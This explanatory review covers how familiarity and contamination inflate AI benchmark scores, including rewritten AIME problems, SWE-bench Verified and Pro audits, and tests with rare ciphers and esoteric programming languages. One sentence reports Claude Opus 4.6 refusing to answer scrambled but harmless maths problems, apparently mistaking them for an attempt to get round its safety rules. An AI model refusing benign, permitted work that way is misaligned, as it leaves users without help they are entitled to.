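Cheng and colleagues gave 16 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, five attempts at each original and new problem. They put three other benchmarks through the same pipeline as the 2024 AIME.

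| Benchmark | Original problems | New versions | Score gap | Models that scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | 14.21 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | 7.08 | 16 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 57.30% | 1.04 | 10 of 16 |
| GSM8K | 94.85% | 95.20% | −0.35 | 1 of 16 |

Part of the 14-point drop on AIME 2024 could come from some of the new problems being harder. One original problem is about colouring the corners of an octagon, and its new version has 12 corners. Gemini 3 Pro solved the octagon. On the new version it correctly handled the cases with up to four corners of one colour, which were all the octagon required, but made a mistake in the case with five. It may have relied on a familiar solution, but the new problem is also longer. In another pair, the new version looks easier. DeepSeek V3.2 solved a problem about placing chips on a 5×5 grid, then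 failed on a 1×2 grid because it treated the grid as a 2×2 square.

Beyond-AIME is the control. Its 100 problems are at least as hard as the hardest in the AIME, but far fewer people use it, so models are less likely to have seen its problems in training. Scores on Beyond-AIME barely dropped when its problems were rewritten, which suggests that rewriting does not in itself make competition problems much harder. Eleven of the 100 rewritten versions only restated the originals, because the pipeline had failed to produce a valid template. Even if the whole drop came from the other 89, scores on those would have fallen by only about 1.2 points.

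Subtracting the control's gap gives an estimate of the effect of familiarity. As in the two-copy design for IFEval and IFBench, let $D$ be the added difficulty, here from rewriting, and $F$ the effect of familiarity. If $D$ is the same for both benchmarks and the control is unfamiliar, then

$$G_{\text{AIME}} = D + F, \qquad G_{\text{control}} = D$$

so that

$$F = G_{\text{AIME}} - G_{\text{control}} = 14.2 - 1.0 = 13.2$$

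The 95% confidence interval for this excess runs from 9.9 to 16.4 points, and the excess appeared in all 16 models. Economists use the same subtraction, called difference in differences, to estimate a policy's effect by comparing a place that adopted it with one that didn't.

The method could be used on any benchmark with a suitable control. Both sets of items have to be rewritten in the same way and given to the same models. The control should be about as hard as the familiar test, and rewriting should affect both in the same way. If models have also seen some of the control, the subtraction will underestimate familiarity.

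The control also shouldn't consist of problems chosen because models failed on them. Such problems tend to become easier when rewritten, since part of their difficulty was specific to the exact version. Cheng and colleagues saw this with AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems chosen to challenge strong models. When they tried to make those problems harder, the average score rose from 32% to 45%.

GSM8K is the most widely circulated of the four benchmarks, yet its average score did not fall when its problems were rewritten. Models that reliably solve school problems gain little from having seen them before. The rewriting may also have fixed some faulty questions, which would hide a small drop in scores. In a separate test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed 28 of the 1,319 original problems but only 10 of the new versions.

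### How far to trust the 13 points

The confidence interval accounts for differences between models but not for the choice of problems, of which there were only 30. Each problem had two new versions, so a 14-point drop corresponds to between eight and nine of the 60 new versions. If that many had become too hard for every model, all 16 models would still have scored lower and the result would look much the same, so the agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems.

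Several other results still support familiarity as the explanation. Scores on AIME 2024 fell by 12.8 points when Gemini 3 Pro wrote the templates instead of GPT-5, and by 15.1 points when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them. Both models wrote new versions of the same 30 problems, so a quirk of GPT-5's rewriting did not cause the drop.

AIME 2025 is probably a closer match to AIME 2024 than Beyond-AIME is, because it comes from the same competition. The pipeline changed the problems from both years by about the same amount, but scores fell only half as far on the 2025 problems, which had been public for a year less. If the general style of AIME problems caused the drop, scores should have fallen by similar amounts for both years. The 7-point difference between the drops could be a cautious estimate of the effect of the extra year of exposure, although it also rests on 30 problems a year.

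The result for GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fits less well. The average score was almost the same on the original questions (79.3%) and on 871 new versions (79.4%). Cheng and colleagues don't use it as a control because language models, not programs, validated its answers. Still, it shows that a benchmark can be hard and popular with little gap between scores on the original and new questions.

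Losses on AIME 2024 varied a lot. MiniMax M2 lost 29 points, while GPT-5.1's chat version, which started much lower, lost less than 3. GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting lost 17 points on the 2024 problems but almost none on the 2025 problems. GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth, so familiarity with the problems can change how models rank.

None of this shows how the models became familiar with the problems. They may have trained on the exact text, discussions of the solutions or close imitations. Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a competition held after every model's training data ends, which would be a more decisive test. If they are right, the gap should disappear.

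### Changing the story, and scrambling the text

AI systems now prove major open theorems, so these gaps concern particular test items and do not show that the systems cannot do mathematics. The gaps can still distort comparisons between models, and other tests from 2026 show roughly how large they remain.

*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) kept the numbers and answers of GSM8K problems but changed the story. For example, a problem about a spreading infection might become one about a rumour. It did the same to problems from GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus, another collection of altered GSM8K problems. The table shows how many points scores fell compared with GSM8K, on average across 14 model set-ups and for GPT-5 at medium reasoning.

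| Change to GSM8K | Average drop | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| New story | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| GSM-Symbolic with new story | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| GSM-Plus | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| GSM-Plus with new story | 13.5 | 9.1 |

These drops are larger than one would expect from VeRA, where new versions of GSM8K did not lower the models' scores. Part of the reason is that the team filtered the new problems by first giving each one to three other models. A problem that all three solved stayed only if its wording was moderately similar to the original's. The final set therefore has disproportionately many problems that are hard for language models, while the original GSM8K problems were not selected this way. With the strictest filter, which removes every problem that all three solved, the average relative drop reached about 28%.

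Some of the new problems are also unclear. In one, a shopper starts with $1,100 and has $11 left after buying $1 worth of crackers and some pretzels at a dollar each, so she bought 1,088 pretzels. In a related version, the shopper "spent $1100" and had 1% of her money left as change. Taken literally, that makes the answer 1,099 instead of 1,088. Human reviewers checked the whole set and rated fewer than 3% of the problems below their quality threshold, but a few unclear problems would matter when the drop is only 3 or 4 points.

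*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. It used 13 alterations, such as reversing the order of the words or mixing in a second problem letter by letter. In most cases the prompt explained how to undo the change. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's drop came mostly from refusals to answer, perhaps because the model misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its safety rules.

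Models with downloadable weights did much worse, with average losses of 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for the small Nemotron-7B. These figures don't measure mathematical ability alone, because unscrambling is extra work and an answer counted as wrong if the model ran out of space. The type of scrambling affected even a leading model's results. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when their text ran back and forth across the lines of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns, an arrangement that is surely much rarer in training data.

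## SWE-bench Verified: a coding test drawn from twelve repositories

SWE-bench Verified is the best-known coding test built from real bugs that programmers had already fixed in public. It has 500 tasks from twelve projects, and nearly half the tasks come from Django. Researchers have mostly built coding tests this way because a bug in a real project depends on thousands of lines of surrounding code, so they can't create new versions as easily as a program can change the numbers in a mathematics problem. Models do worse when researchers disguise the projects, which suggests that familiarity raises their scores. OpenAI, which selected the 500 tasks in 2024, stopped using them in February 2026.

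### How a task works

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each project there has a repository, which holds its files and their history. Users post bug reports and requests, called issues, and programmers submit fixes. A fix often comes with tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 issues paired with fixes and tests, drawn from twelve repositories of Python code.

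The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. It works as an agent that can search and edit files and run commands, and a surrounding program, called a scaffold or harness, carries out these actions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two sets of hidden tests that grade the result. The tests in one set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check that the bug is gone. Those in the other set passed before and after, so they check that nothing else broke. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

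Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, and some reject other correct fixes. In one task, a user reports that a setting in the machine-learning library scikit-learn has no effect. The hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording that the programmers agreed on in a discussion the model can't see.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, and OpenAI dropped the 68.3% in which any reviewer found a serious fault. OpenAI then kept as many of the longer tasks as possible and filled the remaining places at random. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the Verified set. The Verified set has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

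### Small fixes, mostly in Django

Nearly half of the 500 tasks come from Django, a toolkit for building websites, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025). Django, SymPy, Sphinx, Matplotlib and scikit-learn together account for over 80% of the tasks, and the five smallest projects supply about 8%.

Most of the fixes are short. The table gives the reviewers' estimates of how long an experienced engineer would need to write them, and the average length of the human fix.

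| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | – |

The time estimates may be too low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had engineers fix four of the tasks in the shortest group, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

The score is an average over tasks, so a 10-point improvement on Django raises it by almost 5 points, while the same improvement on all five of the smallest projects raises it by only 0.8. Two models with the same overall score could therefore differ widely on code that resembles the other eleven projects.

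Models have also had ample opportunity to learn Django. Its code is public and widely used, and half of the benchmark's issues date from 2020 or earlier.

### Naming the file without seeing the code

One way to test for familiarity is to ask a question that the model shouldn't be able to answer from the information it is given. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the project's name and the text of the issue, and asked them to name a file that the human fix had changed.

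| Source of the issues | Number | OpenAI's o3 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 69% | 64% |
| Newer issues, same twelve projects | 217 | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 50% |
| Projects in the language C# | 75 | 30% | 25% |

Some issues mention the file to be fixed. When Liang and colleagues left out issues with file paths or import statements, o3 still named the right file for 70% of the Verified tasks and 47% of the tasks from other Python projects.

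Reviewers selected the Verified issues for clear descriptions, which may make them easier, but this can't explain much. The models averaged only about 3 points lower on the rest of SWE-bench, which consists of tasks that did not make the final 500. All ten scored another 9 to 19 points lower on newer issues from the same projects. The models had probably seen many of the older issues together with their fixes.

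Liang and colleagues also conclude that models are biased towards the twelve projects. The averages give little support for this, because models did equally well on newer issues from those projects and on issues from other popular projects.

*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) used a stricter task, in which the model had to name every file that the fix changed. Given only the issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this for 65% of the Verified tasks, but for 12% of issues from five other well-known Python projects and 12% to 17% of issues in two sets from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated collection.

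Naming every file is easier when a fix changes only one, so this measure probably favours Verified, whose fixes are small. If one correct file is enough, the gap narrows to 73% against 34% to 43%. When the researchers also supplied a list of the project's files, Claude found at least one correct file for 84% of the Verified tasks and 87% of the SWE-rebench issues from January 2025. An agent taking the real test can list the files itself, so memorising their names may help a model less than the first results suggest.

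### Disguising the repositories

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents solve disguised versions of the Verified tasks to measure how much familiarity adds to the score. The researchers reworded each issue and renamed files, classes and functions throughout the project, so that Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". They also reordered the functions in the relevant files and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. A program then restored the original names in the agent's solution, and the usual hidden tests graded it.

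| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop | Drop from renaming alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | – |

Gemini's scores cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination, which may be why they fell the most. Rewording the issue had almost no effect on the other three models.

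The disguise might make code harder to understand, since "Ledger" is a poor name for a database query. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 issues that programmers had posted after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model scored 17.3% with and without the disguise. The subtraction used for the AIME problems would then put the effect of familiarity at about 11 points.

However, 17.3% is only 19 tasks. On Verified, the disguise reduced the number of tasks GPT-5.4-mini solved by about a quarter. A proportional drop here would be four or five tasks, and chance variation could easily hide it.

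The number of actions is better evidence. GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions on the disguised Verified tasks, but only 8% more on the disguised new ones. Most of the extra actions on Verified were searching and reading, as one would expect if the model normally knows where to look. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

Surface familiarity explains only part of the 30-point gap between GPT-5.4-mini's scores on Verified and on the new issues. The new issues may be harder or have more faulty tests, and the model may remember fixes in a form that survives renaming. The cause of a similar gap is also unclear in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, for which Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) collected 1,319 issues from 93 projects. The best agent did much worse on these than on Verified, and the researchers suggest overfitting as a reason. But an automated process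 selected their tasks, whereas developers had screened those in Verified, and GPT-4o scored twice as high on the screened set as on the original SWE-bench.

### Why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark

Between mid-2025 and February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark: faulty tests, which make scores too low, and contamination, which makes them too high.

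OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that the issue didn't mention. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour beyond what the issue described. For example, a SymPy issue describes one bug, but the tests cover three.

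The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark. If they were all impossible, a model could score at most about 84% without knowing the expected answers. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty.

Tests can also be too lenient. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of the fixes that passed were wrong.

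Contamination may have raised GPT-5.2's score. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning includes the detail that Django added this parameter around version 4.1. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks from memory, contamination added 6.2 points to its score.

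OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some human-written fixes, and Gemini recited one task and its fix when given little more than the task's ID number. OpenAI does not say how many tasks were affected. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with human judges and found signs of recall in more than 65% of tasks for every model, and recall of the actual fix or tests in more than 18%.

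The two problems make each other worse. A test that requires an unstated name is nearly impossible to pass for a model that reasons from the issue, but easy for one that remembers the fix. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore mostly reflect better recall. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks in three parts:

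- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects. Scale keeps it private to check later for overfitting to the public set.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from the private code of 18 start-ups. Scale publishes the scores but not the tasks.

SWE-bench Pro addresses several weaknesses of Verified. No project supplies more than 100 tasks, and the average fix changes 107 lines in four files. People added written requirements to each task, including any names the tests expect. The open-source projects all have licences that require anyone who distributes modified versions to share the code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues hoped this would discourage companies from training on the code.

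In the paper's revised results, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. These gaps may overstate how much models depend on familiar code, because the paper does not make clear whether both sets of runs used the same settings. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives the early public score as 23.3%, only 5.5 points above the paper's best commercial score, 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.1. Commercial code may also be harder to work with for reasons other than unfamiliarity.

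The best public score reached 80.3% within eight months. Wombatech, a website that collected the scores in June 2026, credits Claude Fable 5 with this score, using Anthropic's own scaffold. The site lists best scores of 59.1% with Scale's standard set-up and 47.1% on the commercial set. Each of the three scores came from a different model, so the differences between them don't measure the effect of familiarity. Scale AI says it will not put the held-out results on its public leaderboards, although they would offer a closer comparison with the public set.

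In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the public set. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each of them. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the set, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200, or 27.4%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, as in Verified, even though the added requirements were meant to prevent this. Others were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass.

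If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore pass some of the broken tasks, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory. In February, OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but less than in Verified.

### Evidence of real skill

Memory can't explain everything coding agents do. DeepSeek V4 Flash still solved two-thirds of the Verified tasks when they were disguised. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks from 91 projects in five programming languages. DeepSWE's creators wrote the tasks and solutions themselves and did not add the solutions to the public projects, so a model could not have learned them from a project's history. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) reports that four models released around the start of September 2026 scored between 67.4% and 75.4%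 on it.

In ordinary use, too, agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These tasks are much longer than most of the fixes in Verified, and a model can't complete them by remembering the benchmark.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Companies use coding scores to choose which tools to buy, often without knowing about faults like these. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail, a record of the checks on the benchmark that accompanies every score. For Verified, such a record might look like this:

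| Part of the trail | Entry for SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Manual review | Developers screened 1,699 tasks and removed 68.3%. A later audit of 138 tasks found 82 faulty. |
| Hidden requirements | A list of names and messages that the tests expect but the issues don't mention, such as `get_annotation` |
| Leakage checks | Three leading models reproduced details of some human fixes. |
| Second score | The result on the tasks with no known faults |
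| Remaining uncertainty | The later audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. |

The second score, which excludes the faulty tasks, may be too high. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks, including 30 of the 82 faulty ones. Excluding the faulty tasks raises its score from 80% to 88.5% (370 of 418). OpenAI looked for faults only among tasks that o3 often failed, so this removes unfair failures but leaves in any unfair passes that lenient tests allowed. To find those, an auditor would also have to check a random sample of the tasks that models pass.

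Ganhotra wants companies to apply the same standard to their internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE without explaining what the test contained or how anyone had checked it. A company could keep such a test private to protect it from contamination and still describe its review process. OpenAI's audit of Pro also falls short of the standard, because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task.

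A useful record would also include how each model was run. Marie points out that launch announcements often combine scores from different sources and harnesses in one table. Anthropic reported a score of 26.9% for its Claude Opus 5 model on the AutomationBench test, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model.

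## Common and rare versions of the same task: ciphers, number bases and programming languages

On the coding tests, familiarity was hard to separate from difficulty, because bugs in less familiar projects may also be harder to fix. A cleaner comparison uses pairs of tasks that need the same procedure but differ in how often they appear in text, such as decoding a common cipher and a rare one. Language models from 2022 and 2023 did far worse on many of the rare versions. By 2026 the gap depended heavily on whether a model could run code itself. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could not, it solved at most 11% of a set of short problems in any of five obscure programming languages. When it could, it solved nearly all of them in four of those languages.

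### What a matched pair controls

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With the letters numbered from 0 to 25, a coded letter $y$ and a shift of $k$ give the original letter

$$x = (y - k) \bmod 26$$

where "mod 26" means that the count continues from Z after passing A. The procedure is the same for every $k$. People use a shift of 13, or rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints on online forums, while few people use a shift of 2. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) puts rot-13 at about 60 times as common as rot-2 in internet text.

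When the two versions of a task are about equally hard, the added difficulty of the rare one, $D$, is close to zero, so the whole score gap estimates the effect of familiarity, $F$. For these two ciphers, $D$ may even be negative, since counting back two letters is easier for a person than counting back thirteen.

Comparing a model's scores on common and rare versions of the same task tests whether it depends on having seen many examples of that kind of task, whereas new versions of a mathematics problem test whether it depends on having seen that particular problem. For this comparison, researchers need to know roughly how often each version occurs in the training data. Most developers keep their data private, so researchers usually count occurrences in public text or code instead.

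### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

In an early study, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text in which they could count how often each term appeared. They gave the models a few worked examples followed by problems in arithmetic and unit conversion. Accuracy was consistently higher when the terms in a problem were common in the Pile. In some cases it was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common 10% of terms than for the least common 10%.

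That result is extreme, and the problems were not exact pairs. Common numbers are often small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. A closer match would be 24 × 18 and 23 × 18, which need the same steps.

### Common and rare ciphers

*Embers* tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on shift ciphers. One message decodes to "Well, if they don't come, so be it." GPT-4 decoded it correctly from rot-13, but from rot-2 it produced "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

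GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages whose letters had been shifted 1, 3 or 13 places along the alphabet, but fewer than 3% of those with any other shift. Difficulty can't explain this pattern, because a shift of 2 should be no harder to decode than a shift of 3.

Both models could spell nearly all of 1,000 words that they process as single chunks. They therefore had the information they needed for letter-by-letter tasks, which might otherwise put language models at a disadvantage because they process text in chunks.

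The team built several other pairs. In one, the model forms an acronym from the first letters of a list of words, or from the second letters. In another, it calculates $(9/5)x + 32$, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, or $(7/5)x + 31$, which has no such use. These pairs are slightly less closely matched than the ciphers, since finding a word's second letter takes a little more work than finding its first.

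### Probable and improbable answers

In a second type of comparison, the *Embers* team kept the cipher the same and changed how probable the answer was. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words of the result:

- *High probability:* "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- *Medium probability:* "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
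- *Low probability:* "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

A correct decoding procedure would work equally well on all three. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences and 13% of the low-probability ones, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). Each set had 100 sentences, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. GPT-4's mistakes tended to make the text more ordinary. For example, it turned the invented name "Annathon" into "Annabeth".

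*Embers of Autoregression* explains this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second is how probable the answer is as ordinary text. For a cipher, only the first factor should matter, because exactly one answer fits. But a model that has not fully learned the procedure will give several candidates some chance of fitting, and the second factor can then determine which one it outputs.

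Suppose that, by the model's estimate, the right answer fits the message 20 times as well as a near miss, but the near miss is 100 times as probable in ordinary text. The model will then rate the wrong answer five times as probable as the right one. If it were better at the cipher and the first ratio were 10,000, it would rate the right answer 100 times as probable as the wrong one. The bias towards common text should therefore shrink as models learn the procedure more exactly.

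### Addition in base 9

The main objection to these comparisons is that rare versions may be harder for anyone. Number bases are the usual example, because people also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with one assumption changed. In one of them, the model adds two-digit numbers in another base. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a carry occurs at nine instead of ten. To add 46 and 35, a person would first add 6 and 5, which makes one nine with two left over, then write 2 and carry 1. The result is 82, whereas base 10 gives 81.

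The researchers used bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. To check that a model understood each base, they also asked it which number comes next. The models did substantially worse in these bases than in base 10, but still solved some of the problems.

People would probably do worse in base 9 too, mainly because they have practised base 10 since childhood, which is also an effect of familiarity. Base 9 isn't intrinsically harder, since it has fewer single-digit sums to learn than base 10. But a person who forgets to carry at nine still understands addition, which weakens the conclusion that a model doesn't understand addition if it fails in base 9.

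The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rare. Frequency is a more likely explanation than difficulty, because base 8 is hardly easier than base 9, and base 16 has more digits than the other three.

### What changed with reasoning models

*Embers* claimed only that rare tasks are harder for language models, not that they are impossible. The team mostly asked models for an answer directly, and noted that prompting a model to work step by step can make it much more accurate.

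In 2024 the team repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming acronyms from the second letters of words. The gap between probable and improbable cases was smaller, but o1 was still more accurate on the probable ones and used fewer reasoning tokens on them.

Models also do extra work when they program in unfamiliar languages. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* compares five recent models on problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, carefully controlling for difficulty. Token use differed sharply between languages. In unfamiliar languages, the models repeatedly wrote programs that did not compile, and they sometimes drafted a solution in Python first. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would not measure this extra work.

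### EsoLang-Bench

Esoteric programming languages are an extreme case, because programmers invent them as jokes or puzzles and almost nobody uses them for work. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and tested models on them in five such languages. The problems range from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. A program counts as a solution only if it passes all six of a problem's tests.

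The common version of the task uses the same problems in Python and JavaScript. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 in both languages, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B each solved 79. The table compares these results with the best score in each esoteric language across five models and five ways of prompting them. It also gives the number of GitHub repositories tagged with each language's name.

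| Language | What a program consists of | Repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Characters on a grid that the program can cross in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Nested functions without variables | 25 | 1.2% |
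| Shakespeare | Dialogue between characters in a play | 11 | 2.5% |

The models received documentation for the language in every condition. Adding three solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 points. Letting a model revise its program up to five times after seeing the test results helped somewhat more and produced the best score, 11.2%. Adding a second model as a critic did not raise scores further. The models solved problems only from the easiest quarter of the set.

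The lowest scores are difficult to interpret. Sharma and Chopra write that the solved examples did not reveal answers to test problems, but the examples they list are themselves test problems. A model that copied the three example solutions would have scored 3.8%. GPT-5.4, given the examples, scored 2.5% in Brainfuck and 0% in Whitespace. Either the list is wrong or something other than ignorance of the language lowered the scores.

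When writing Whitespace programs, models kept adding visible characters such as formatting marks. Sharma and Chopra say the language ignores such characters, but their interpreter (the program that runs the code) rejected any program containing them. Some of these programs would have failed anyway, because the spaces in any added English text count as commands. Still, the 0% score may be partly due to the interpreter's strictness.

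### Are esoteric languages just harder?

These languages differ from Python much more than rot-2 differs from rot-13, because the same problem requires a very different program. Adding two integers takes one line of Python, while one working Brainfuck solution is 24,500 characters long. The Brainfuck program has to read each number digit by digit, keep track of signs and carries, and convert the result back into characters.

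The scores also don't rise with the number of repositories. Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Brainfuck or Whitespace but the highest score of the five. It has built-in commands for reading whole numbers and doing arithmetic, which Brainfuck lacks, so it probably scores higher because it is easier to program in.

Sharma and Chopra reply that AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made mathematical discoveries, so difficulty alone should not push scores close to zero. Those results show that models can solve hard problems, but Brainfuck may still be harder than Python. A proof may depend on one good idea, whereas a long Brainfuck program fails if a single step moves to the wrong memory cell. One of the researchers wrote working solutions to most of the problems using the same documentation, but could test them along the way, and there is no comparison with other programmers.

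They acknowledge that establishing the cause would take a controlled experiment. Researchers could create a true matched pair by inventing small languages of equal complexity and varying how much of each one a model sees in training.

In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied Cangjie, a recent general-purpose language, and wrote that models' coding skill typically collapses in languages they don't know. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* covers four other languages, some of them derived from Python. With documentation and a few examples, models wrote some correct programs, but far fewer than in common languages.

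### When models could run the code

The low scores soon rose. In March 2026, the EsoLang-Bench project page listed a score of 13.8% in Brainfuck for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In June, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents that could edit files and run programs any number of times. The agents had three attempts at the hidden tests for each problem. The study excluded Unlambda because the interpreter was too slow.

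GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems in the other four languages. It came out in early March, the same month Sharma and Chopra published the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have trained on these problems. The table shows its Brainfuck scores under different conditions.

| GPT-5.4 in Brainfuck | Problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation only, one attempt | 2 |
| Up to five revisions after test results | 5 |
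| Agent with unlimited test runs, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Same agent, free to write programs that generate Brainfuck | 79 |

The first two results come from the original study, and the set-ups differed in other ways. For example, Sharma and Chopra present a Shakespeare program containing the line "You are 72" as a verified solution, but the later instructions tell agents that this line is invalid. The last two results come from a single study and differ mainly in whether the agent could use a generator.

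A generator is a program in a familiar language that writes the Brainfuck code. In one session, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program to add two integers directly in Brainfuck, but the program failed. Opus then wrote a Python library that tracked the memory cells by name, used it to produce the 24,500-character solution, and reused it for later problems. Nobody had told the agents to write generators. GPT-5.4 did almost as well with generators in JavaScript (77 problems) and Rust (79).

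The agents therefore solved the rare version largely by turning it into a common one. GPT-5.4 can now give users working Brainfuck programs, but it solves 50 fewer problems when it has to write Brainfuck directly. Some of that drop is due to the language's difficulty rather than its rarity, because a generator also helps with the bookkeeping that makes Brainfuck hard for people.

### Which models failed, and why

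The agents' scores differed far more in these languages than on ordinary coding tests. The table includes Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 hard command-line tasks for agents.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average in four esoteric languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 75.1% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 59.1% | 66.3% |
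| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 60.0% | 32.5% |
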